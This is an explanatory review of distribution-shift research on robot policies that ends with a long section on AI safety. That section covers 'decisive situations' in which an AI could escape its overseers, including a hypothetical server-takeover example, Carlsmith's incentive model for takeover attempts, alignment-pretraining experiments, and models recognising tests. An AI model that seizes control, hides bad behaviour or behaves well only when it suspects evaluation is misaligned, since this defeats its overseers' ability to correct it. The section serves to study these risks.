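The policy had probably learned where each object tends to be without learning to find it. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that VLAs keep their motor skills but lose the link between words and objects. The results on new pairings support this best, since the robot still grasped something in 31% of episodes but almost never approached the right object. The placement results support it less well, because with medium and large regions SmolVLA nearly always reached the right object but often failed to grasp it, which is a failure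 of motor skill.

### The 2026 systems

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) has the widest comparison of current policies. It tests 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the episode and 20 made during it. Some of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), and others are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

Success fell for every policy, by an average of 32 points for changes before the episode and 26.5 points for changes during it. The table shows a selection. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, give each policy's distance in points from a line fitted on the logit scale to all 17 policies, as in a calculation of effective robustness.

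| Policy | No change | Changes before | Changes during | Distance from line, before | Distance from line, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | −2.5 | −5.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4 | 60.0 | 63.9 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | +8.3 | +9.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 | −6.5 | −8.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | +5.5 | +3.1 |
| Cosmos Policy (world-action) | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 | +4.2 | −2.6 |
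| FastWAM (world-action) | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 | −1.7 | +2.7 |

The paper concludes that high success on the unaltered tasks doesn't imply strong robustness. The fitted line only partly supports this. Success on the unaltered tasks accounts for about 71% of the variation between policies for changes made before the episode and 84% for changes made during it, though much of that fit comes from two weak policies, OpenVLA and π0. Among policies that all succeed about 97% of the time without changes, success after changes made before the episode still ranges from 56% to 71%. π0.5 is the furthest above the line for both kinds of change.

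These distances compare pretrained policies with one another. The 17 policies don't include a matched one without pretraining, so the benchmark can't show how much robustness pretraining adds.

The next table gives success rates for individual changes, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Change | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | OpenVLA-OFT | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
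| Reworded instruction | 93.3 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| New colour or texture on the objects | 92.5 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| New texture on the table | 94.2 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| Target object moved or turned | 73.3 | 72.5 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Target object moved during the episode | 50.4 | 49.6 | 5.4 | 52.5 |
| Target replaced by a different version | 51.3 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Obstacle in the way | 17.5 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 88.7 |
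| Camera shifted | 0.0 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| Altered timing, such as a fixed delay | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

These four policies handle new wording, colours and textures almost perfectly. Their performance drops much more when an object is moved, and three of them almost always fail with an obstacle or a delay. A moved object requires different movements, unlike new wording or colours. A shifted camera leaves the correct movements unchanged but changes how they relate to the image.

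There are exceptions. π0 lost 17.5 points when the instruction changed but only 5 when the camera shifted. With image degradations such as noise or blur, FastWAM got about 10% and π0.5 got 92%. LingBot-VA, the policy with the highest in-distribution success, succeeded in about 1% of episodes in a test of recovery from a disturbance, compared with about 65% for π0.5.

Combined changes lowered success far more than single changes. Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time when the opening where an object had to go changed shape and position, and 99.2% when the objects changed colour. With both changes, it succeeded 12.9% of the time. The four other policies in this test also fell to between 9% and 13%. These rates are close to 12.5%, the share of episodes that come from one of the eight tasks, so the combination may have made the other seven tasks impossible for any policy. The human review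 described in the paper seems to cover only single changes, so it doesn't rule this out.

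## What makes a robot policy work in new scenes and with new objects?

Varied training data help robot policies much as they help image classifiers. A policy trained in many rooms works better in a new room than one trained on more demonstrations from the same few rooms. But variety mostly helps with the kinds of change it covers, and it can make a policy worse if it is badly arranged.

### Environments, objects and demonstrations

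*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well robot policies work in new places and with new objects of the same kind, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Each policy learned a single task and was tested only on that task. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which is easier to carry around than a robot.

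One main task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. The other was to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward. For each task, the team collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs, then tested them in eight new environments with two new objects in each. A tester gave up to 3 points for each step of the task, and the score S is the share of possible points.

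The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs, X:

1 − S = β · X^α,

where α is negative. The same form fitted when the team varied only the objects or only the environments. From the fit for the mouse task, they predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. With 32 pairs, the policy scored 0.933. Together, these two figures imply an α of about −0.5, so the distance from a perfect score halves each time the number of pairs quadruples. The last few points are therefore expensive. Each fit has only six data points, too few to tell whether some errors would remain however many environments the team added, and nobody has tested the prediction.

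Extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. In the largest collection, with four objects in each of 16 environments, policies trained on 6,400 demonstrations did no better than those trained on 800. Adding environments still helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

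The team then used these results to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings per task. The resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in eight new environments with new objects.

This resembles the finding that models trained on random fractions of ImageNet stay on the same trend line. However, the team tested policies only in new settings, so we can't calculate effective robustness or tell how much of each gain came from doing the task better in general. The team also didn't test the policies on new tasks.

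*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) repeated the mouse experiment with 64 environment-object pairs and also found power-law trends, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88. But its main experiments show that extra demonstrations can still help if they target a policy's mistakes. A phone app displays the movement the current policy would make, and the user records a correction wherever it looks wrong. Across four tasks, this was up to twice as data-efficient as collecting ordinary demonstrations. In a block-sorting task, 48 corrections from one scene raised the average score in other scenes from 0.66 to 0.87. Taking 12 corrections from each of four scenes raised it to 0.93, but those scenes probably included the ones used for testing, so the higher score isn't clear evidence of better transfer.

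### How pooled datasets create shortcuts

Open X-Embodiment, the largest public robot dataset, pools more than a million demonstrations from many separate collections. Policies trained on it still make strange mistakes. In one simulated test, three of these policies were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the dataset.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalization to how the training data were combined. If one laboratory always films from the left and picks up cups, while another always films from the right and picks up spoons, the camera angle predicts the object perfectly in the pooled data, so a policy can ignore its instructions.

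To formalise this, Xing and colleagues let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the object's position and the instruction, and v for what doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Within each dataset, u and v are independent. Their measure of how much the two are related across the pooled data is

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) ),

where I is the information that one gives about the other and H is entropy, a measure of variety. Ī is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints, positions or instructions in common, it works out to

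Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within both datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one object position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, all four entropies are 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī falls to one third.

Even after this fall, the viewpoint still identifies exactly which dataset an example came from, and therefore which group of positions to expect, though no longer a single position. The datasets have to overlap to break the link between viewpoint and position completely. Xing and colleagues also prove an upper limit on Ī that falls as the datasets share more positions and viewpoints. The limit reaches zero when they share all of them, provided the shared values are also about equally common in each dataset.

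Xing and colleagues tested the idea on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the previous section. Each training set combined two groups of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own set of object positions. The test paired the viewpoints from one group with the object positions from the other. They varied how diverse each group was and how far apart the groups were. They used three models: MiniVLA, a small VLA; Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions; and π0, which was already pretrained on large robot datasets.

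When the groups were narrow and far apart, all three models relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded on swapped pairings. More variety within the groups, or less distance between them, reduced reliance on this shortcut and raised success above zero. Diffusion Policy was an exception in that it didn't benefit from more object positions, probably because it had no instruction specifying which object mattered.

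More variety also reduced success in one experiment. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in the dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint identified the task. MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the pairings, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the new data contained neither of the swapped pairings. Adding computer-generated views from the other camera position instead raised success to only 55%. These are small experiments with two groups of data, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge they didn't identify which shortcuts policies learn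 from the full Open X-Embodiment dataset.

### The same data, different shortcuts

The data are only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, with a different camera viewpoint for each task, and swapped the viewpoints in testing. The table shows the results when the viewpoints were furthest apart. The shortcut rate is how often the policy attempted the task paired with that viewpoint in training instead of the one it was instructed to do.

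| Policy | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate | Success, swapped pairings, after "task scrubbing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 34% | 4% | 17% | 64% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% |

SmolVLA, a much smaller model than the other two, never took the shortcut but still failed on nine out of ten swapped pairings. A policy can therefore attempt the right task and fail to complete it from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

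How prone a policy was to shortcuts depended heavily on its underlying vision-language model. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the one in SmolVLA, the variant with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, was the most prone to shortcuts. The variant with Qwen2.5-VL also took many shortcuts, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best average scores on general vision-language benchmarks. To find where the shortcuts came from, they blocked parts of the input at different layers. In the early layers of every model they examined, visual information pushed the policy's internal state towards the wrong task. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak in π0.

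Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to identify the current task from the visual features, while the rest of the visual network learns to make this harder. The visual clue keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. This removed the shortcut in π0 and in a version of SmolVLA without robot pretraining. The standard SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove, but its success on the swapped pairings also rose sharply. For π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs, and success on the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

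The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the method partly by its success on the swapped pairings, which a developer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. They also tested only two tasks at a time. But the method also worked on a real robot, where SmolVLA's success rate with a misleading cup colour and background rose from 47.5% to 92.5%.

### Variety in scenes and variety in objects

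In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) directly compared two kinds of variety. They started from π0.5 and improved it by trial and error in MolmoSpaces, a simulator in which the robot picks up household objects in many homes. Their main experiments used 1 to 144 training tasks, each a combination of object and scene.

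They compared three methods:

- fine-tuning the policy on its own successful attempts;
- training a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow a movement, then having π0.5 propose 32 movements and executing the one with the highest estimate;
- using a critic to train the policy itself, so that it proposes better movements.

Training on one task made the policies worse with new objects. As the number of tasks grew, the two critic-based methods stopped forgetting and began to improve, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 with new objects. Fine-tuning on successful attempts generalized much less.

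To separate the effects of scene and object variety, Korniak and colleagues trained some policies on one object in up to 16 scenes, and others on many objects with one scene each. Training on more scenes improved the policy in new scenes, but on new objects it was hardly better than the original π0.5. Training on more objects made it better than π0.5 both in new scenes and on new objects. They suggest this is because a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object may need a different grasp. Another possible reason is that each added object came with its own scene, so the policies trained on many objects may also have had more varied scenes.

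Even among objects, success improved mostly on those that resembled the training objects. With the frozen policy and a critic, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training tasks grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers. The method that trains the policy with a critic got better at forks and knives once spatulas were in the training set. However, it made π0.5 much worse at picking up wine bottles, with 12% success even after training on all 144 tasks. The benefit may also depend on the benchmark, since on LIBERO, where tasks differ more from one another, training on more tasks mainly reduced forgetting and didn't produce similar gains on new tasks.

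A policy may not need new demonstrations to handle changes in appearance. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained a policy's image network on still pictures of the same scene from different viewpoints, with different lighting and clutter. The training objective rewards similar internal representations for pictures of the same state and different ones for pictures of different states. This raised average success under such changes by about 40% compared with training on demonstrations alone. Mixing in DROID, a large and varied robot dataset, gave little improvement with new viewpoints, but using DROID with the new objective helped much more. How much varied data helps can therefore depend on the training objective.

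### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people doing chores are a cheaper source of variety than robot demonstrations. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025) tested whether π0.5 could learn from them. People wore head and wrist cameras while doing household tasks, and software tracked their hands. The team treated the hand movements as if they came from another robot and fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human and robot data, using 3 to 5 hours of human video per task.

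In each task, one element appeared only in the human videos.

| Task | Shown only in human videos | Score, robot data only | Score, with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Each score comes from 20 to 40 trials, so the smaller differences could partly be chance. The policies trained only on robot data put eggs into cartons more or less at random, but they learned to sort the eggs when human videos were added to the training data.

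Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different amounts of robot pretraining. At the lowest level, the model had only its general vision-language pretraining. The next four levels added 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the scene-task combinations in the team's data for the target robots, and the last level also added data from other kinds of robot. Human videos gave no benefit at the first two levels, clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped most when the pretraining included the other robots. On the dresser task, they may even have hurt the policies with less pretraining.

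Without human videos, wider pretraining steadily improved the table and spice-rack tasks but helped on the dresser task only at the highest level of variety. Performance on the egg task soon levelled off. None of the robot data showed sorting by colour, so adding other kinds of variety didn't teach it. Wider pretraining did make the policy better at learning sorting from the human videos, much as CLIP models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

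The team's explanation is that varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot movements in similar ways. In two-dimensional maps of the model's internal states, the human and robot data overlapped more as pretraining became more varied, which supports this explanation, but such maps are only suggestive. The pretraining levels probably also differ in the amount of data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

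### Separating web pretraining from robot data

The strongest policies all combine web pretraining with robot data, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A few experiments remove one of the two.

The 2024 scaling study tested whether its policies needed a pretrained image network. They used DINOv2, which had learned from images without captions. On the pouring task, with about 1,800 demonstrations from 32 settings, fine-tuning the whole pretrained network gave a score of 0.90 in new settings. Training the same network from random weights gave 0.03, and keeping the pretrained network frozen gave 0.00. The policy therefore needed both pretraining and fine-tuning on robot data to do well on this task. Larger pretrained networks also did better, with scores of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three increasing sizes.

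The difference between 0.90 and 0.03 does not establish effective robustness. The large network trained from scratch on 1,800 demonstrations may never have learned to pour at all, and the team didn't test it in the settings it had trained in. Brohan and colleagues' comparison of RT-2 with and without pretraining also lacks that test.

Two experiments vary the robot pretraining while keeping the web pretraining. In Kareer and colleagues' study, models with only web pretraining gained nothing from human videos, so the varied robot data supplied something that the web data hadn't. In Gerigk and colleagues' second simulated test, the background colour indicated the task. With the familiar backgrounds, SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of episodes, and a version without robot pretraining succeeded in 95%. When the backgrounds were swapped, the pretrained version never took the shortcut of following the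 colour, while the other version always did. The two had performed almost equally well with the familiar backgrounds, so here robot pretraining clearly changed how the policy responded to the shift. But the pretrained version still completed only 5% of the swapped tasks, and π0 and π0.5, which also had robot pretraining, took the shortcut every time.

The literature lacks an experiment that varies both web pretraining and the variety of robot data, and tests every policy in familiar and new settings. This would be difficult to run because policies without web pretraining may fail even in familiar settings, so they couldn't be compared with pretrained policies at the same in-distribution success rate. Training them on enough robot data to close that gap would also make their data more varied, unless all the extra demonstrations came from the same few rooms.

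## Does broad pretraining cover what would make a decisive situation new?

When image classifiers and robot policies did badly under a shift, developers could usually improve them by collecting examples of the new condition, such as drawings for a classifier or more kitchens for a robot. They can't collect examples of a decisive situation, in which an AI system could act against its overseers, succeed, and leave them unable to undo it. Good behaviour in the first such situation has to come from training on something else.

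### Why nobody can sample a decisive situation

Suppose a company uses an AI system to run its servers, and the monitoring software fails while the system holds the passwords to the backups and the audit logs. The situation is decisive if the system could copy itself elsewhere and lock the staff out for good, but not if an engineer has an offline backup and can cut the power, even if the system reads the same text in both cases. So a developer who adds the offline backup to make the situation safe for training also makes it no longer decisive.

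The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, defines "dangerous inputs" as contexts in which an AI system has a genuine option to go rogue and succeed. Developers need the system to behave safely on these inputs, but they can train and test it only on safe ones. If it takes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

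A system that gets through its first decisive situation without harm provides some evidence for the developers' method, and Carlsmith considers that evidence meaningful. But each later step to a more capable system or a new kind of opportunity is another single attempt. The record would also be biased toward successes, because after a failure there might be nobody able to add it to the training data.

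Safe examples also become scarcer as systems improve. A system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers.

There is still some reason for hope. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. Developers also need good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs that the system will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

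### The argument from coverage

The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Pretrained models cope better with a shift when their training data cover the features that the shift introduces.
2. Internet text covers power, secrecy, betrayal and AI takeover at length.
3. So little in a decisive situation would be new to a model pretrained on that text.
4. So a model that behaves well in ordinary use will probably behave well in a decisive situation too.

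Step 1 fits the image and robot results, but those results measure accuracy and task success, while a decisive situation tests what a system chooses to do. For step 2, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide a rough number in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their filter for discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000 flagged 9.3% of a large collection of web text. Since the filter was meant to catch general discussion of AI, the share about takeover must be much smaller.

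This form of the argument is a reconstruction, but some writers hold views close to it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that an AI takeover is implausible. They say it will be easy to instil human values in an AI, even one that thinks faster than people can directly supervise. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes this passage and criticises it. Their essay also discusses how far developers can see and change what happens inside a network, and what people's own moral development suggests about AI, so refuting the coverage argument would not refute Belrose and Pope.

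Steven Byrnes (2023) argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that competition and poor coordination could lead to a takeover even if the technical problem is easy. He also argued that most of Pope and Belrose's essay would stop applying if developers trained future AI in a different way. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the essay may cover only systems that are not much smarter than people. The commenter was also very optimistic about such systems, and worried mainly about those much smarter than the smartest humans.

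Carlsmith supports a more cautious version in a second essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He points out that pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to shape its motives. Natural selection is a common analogy for AI training because it rewarded having descendants yet produced people who use contraception. But early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness for evolution to attach their motives to.

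Carlsmith also thinks that people who count strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour on new inputs as evidence that it is easier. He compares alignment to image classification, where models make some mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough for real use outside their training distribution. A system with somewhat alien motives might similarly reject the dangerous options it actually meets. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than people.

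*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* puts the opposing view most directly. It predicts that an AI will easily work out what people want, and will care about things that match those wants under training conditions but stop matching them when the conditions and the system's abilities change. On this view, broad pretraining helps the AI understand what people want, but the danger lies in its motivation, so step 4 doesn't follow even if steps 1 to 3 are right.

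### Which features does text cover?

Nobody has measured how well pretraining data cover the features of a decisive situation, so the entries in this table are judgements.

| Feature | What text supplies | What text can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation by money or power | Histories, novels and court cases, from many points of view | What this system stands to gain |
| Absent oversight | Accounts of unwatched employees and failed monitoring | Proof that nobody is watching now |
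| Secrecy and betrayal | Spies, fraud, broken alliances | Little; text covers this well |
| AI takeover | Fiction, forecasts and safety research | A real case |
| The system's own chance of success | Other people's chances, and invented ones | The actual chance in this situation |
| Abilities that nobody has had | Speculation | A record of anyone having them |

Reading about a situation and being in it differ less for a language model than for a robot. A real monitoring failure would probably reach the model as log entries and emails much like those in its training data. Most of the elements would be familiar, but their combination and the fact that they were real would be new.

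The chance of success matters because a patient system and a well-motivated one can behave identically while that chance is low. Carlsmith describes an AI's incentives in terms of four quantities. Satisfaction, S, is how happy the system is with its best permitted option. Ambition, A, is how much it wants the power at stake. Failure aversion, F, is how much it wants to avoid the costs of a failed attempt, and inhibition, I, is how averse it is to the means. One simple way to combine them is to suppose that the system makes an attempt when

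p · A − (1 − p) · F − I > S,

where p is its chance of success.

Suppose two hypothetical systems both have A = 10, F = 10 and S = 1, but one has weak inhibitions (I = 2) and the other has strong ones (I = 12). At a 1% chance of success, the left side is −11.8 for the weakly inhibited system and −21.8 for the other, so both behave well. At 95%, the values are 7 and −3, so only the weakly inhibited system makes the attempt. That system would behave well in every test where it put its chance of success below 65%.

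If developers train a model only where p is close to zero, its behavior at higher p would depend more than usual on pretraining, just as a model fine-tuned only on daytime photographs handles darkness the way pretraining left it. Pretraining text describes how many people behaved when their chances of success rose. But those people could go to prison, needed allies and grew old, so a model might learn that people hold back for those reasons instead of out of principle. An AI system might have none of those reasons to hold back.

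Other conditions are impossible to stage convincingly. Carlsmith mentions a world in which someone has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A developer can write a story in which someone has found the factors, but a system that asks to see them can multiply them and find that they are wrong.

A separate worry is that a system may change in other ways when it gains new abilities. Carlsmith compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to steal your money with giving them the same chance after they have taken an untested drug that enhances intelligence. He recommends that developers increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and then test it thoroughly before it gets any. This would reduce how much is new at once, but some of the new abilities might create dangerous options.

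CLIP's results on drawings suggest that nearly complete coverage may not be enough. Broad training on photographs reduced the number of drawings that CLIP needed, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on almost no drawings still did badly. For decisive situations, the number of real examples is zero. The analogy is loose, because text about people with unchecked power may be closer to a decisive situation than photographs are to drawings. Such text may be more like the paintings and clip art that helped CLIP with sketches it had rarely seen. Even so, partial transfer that would be impressive on a benchmark could be inadequate when a single failure is permanent.

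### Does covering a situation settle the response?

Pretraining text can make a situation completely familiar without determining which response the model will choose. For example, a model trained on Roman history has encountered both Cincinnatus, who gave up absolute power, and Julius Caesar, who kept it.

A model's response may depend on which character it is imitating. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mixture of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when asked to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. If most stories about AI assistants with unchecked power end in betrayal, covering that situation widely in pretraining could make betrayal more likely.

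Good examples can also leave the right answer open. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people may be able to extend their moral practices to a new case in more than one way, and that it isn't clear one of them is correct. A decisive situation might raise such a case if, for example, an AI system had to decide which instructions to follow when its overseers disagreed about who was in charge. Most of the behaviour that worries safety researchers is less subtle. Carlsmith expects that sabotage or an attempted takeover would plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

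One finding suggests that good behaviour might spread from familiar situations to new ones. When Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write flawed code, the models also behaved badly in unrelated ways, including declaring themselves Nazis. If bad behaviours are correlated, good ones may be too, and teaching a model to behave well in ordinary situations might also affect how it behaves in decisive ones. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls this a minor positive update. It treats the result as a sign that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than expected before systems reach dangerous levels of ability.

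The same finding can also support pessimism, since a small amount of bad training worsened behaviour well beyond coding. Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on stories of well-behaved AIs would protect a model against this effect, and found that it didn't.

### What happens when the pretraining text changes

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether pretraining text affects how a model behaves in situations it hasn't trained on. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only what the text contained about AI.

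The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always offers something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety.

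For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated thousands of documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs face similar scenarios. The AI takes the good option in one version of the documents and the bad option in the other. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect carries over. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

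The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad option, before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories of misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

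The last two rows are the best evidence that covering a situation in training doesn't determine how a model responds to it. Both models were trained on about 2,800 documents per matched question, all describing similar scenarios, but one chose the bad option more than five times as often as the other. The filtered model also supports this, since it was trained on much less text about AI than the ordinary model and behaved better.

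The good stories also helped on questions that had no matching documents. They cut the odds of a bad choice by a factor of about 8 on the matched questions and about 10 on the others. However, the unmatched questions come from the same field and concern the same kinds of temptation, so the result shows transfer within a domain that the training text covered, much like training CLIP on drawings of cats and testing it on drawings of dogs.

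The baseline is hard to interpret because a model that understood nothing would choose the bad option half the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% could reflect confusion as much as bad intent. The effect of the good stories is large enough to hold up despite this problem, but the effect of the bad stories is small and disappears on the unmatched questions.

Pretraining still made a large difference after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option on 34% of the matched questions, and the model trained on good stories chose it on 9%.

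Surprisingly, the model that had read stories of misbehaving AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that is familiar with it. This gives the coverage argument some support, since reading about betrayal may help a model recognise and avoid it. But the stories helped only when combined with later training against bad behaviour, and that training cannot use real decisive situations.

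The good stories worked almost as well when the team added them only in the last 1% of training before the conversations. The final model then chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were there throughout. That makes the method easy to adopt, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by only 2 to 4 points. But if so little late text can change a model's behaviour so much, other late training might change it back. The model trained on good stories did get slightly worse during further training, which the team attributes to safety examples that covered misuse by people rather than loss of control. They didn't test the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now use.

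There is some reason to expect such training to matter. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published reasoning by models in their work on scheming. It gave Carlsmith the impression of a "strange, alien mind", although he considers how to interpret it an open question. Those models had also learned from human writing.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple measure and that their models are far behind the leading ones. They trained one model per condition, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The larger problem for decisive situations is that the questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. The model had nothing to gain from any answer, so p was zero in every scenario.

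### Can a system tell a test from the real thing?

If developers could convince a system that a fake opportunity was real, they could see what it would do without taking the risk. Carlsmith calls such opportunities "fake rogue options". He mainly worries that a system smarter than its testers will recognize the fakes and wait for a real opportunity. Creating convincing evidence of, say, a technological breakthrough may also be much harder than detecting that the evidence is fake.

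Models already recognise some tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, the rate at which a model shows that it thinks it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC-AGI colour code although its prompt hadn't mentioned it, which suggests that it recognised the benchmark. The broad pretraining that makes decisive situations familiar probably also makes tests of them familiar, because the web contains benchmarks, papers about them and published examples of staged temptations.

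How much this damages the evidence depends on how many tests a system takes to be real. If a system misbehaves in none of n independent tests, statisticians can put its true rate of misbehaviour below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, that is 0.1%. But suppose the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and takes only a share b of the tests to be real. Only b · n tests then count, and the limit on its misbehaviour in situations it believes are real becomes

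3 / (b · n).

If b is 5%, only 150 of the 3,000 tests count and the limit rises to 2%.

By this reasoning, nearly 80% of the tests would still count at an awareness rate of 20.6%. But testers can only detect awareness that a model reveals, so the true rate could be higher. Awareness may also be concentrated in the tests that matter most, since an unlocked safe with nobody watching looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the tests, so even b = 100% wouldn't extend it to opportunities that nobody knows how to stage.

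Developers might be able to avoid the problem by working on the system's internals. Carlsmith suggests that better tools could let them change a system's beliefs directly instead of staging an elaborate fake scenario. They could also add random noise to its weights or internal signals, which might reveal tendencies it would otherwise hide. He doesn't think developers can count on fake options to detect hidden disloyalty.

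Punishing a model for failing such tests can also teach it to hide what the tests detect, so its scores improve while they stop working. Carlsmith considers it safer to use the tests only to check the results of training, although repeated checks can have the same effect more slowly.

### What indirect tests could show

No benchmark can measure how often a system would misbehave in a real decisive situation, because every benchmark has to be safe to run. An indirect test can still show whether developers can predict a system's behaviour across other distribution shifts.

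Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained not to press a button that provides extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developers want to be sure that it still won't press the button the first time it talks to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training and check that the system doesn't press the button when it talks to them. Unless the system is deliberately misleading its testers, success with those fans is a strong reason to expect success with Dolphins fans.

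This works because groups of football fans are much alike. Carlsmith accepts that the step from safe to dangerous inputs may not resemble any shift that developers can study. Power might corrupt a system, or its good behaviour might prove brittle when it has new options, and small, safe versions of these effects might miss what matters in the real ones. The noisy-digit experiments show how this can happen, since networks that did well at one level of noise failed at the next.

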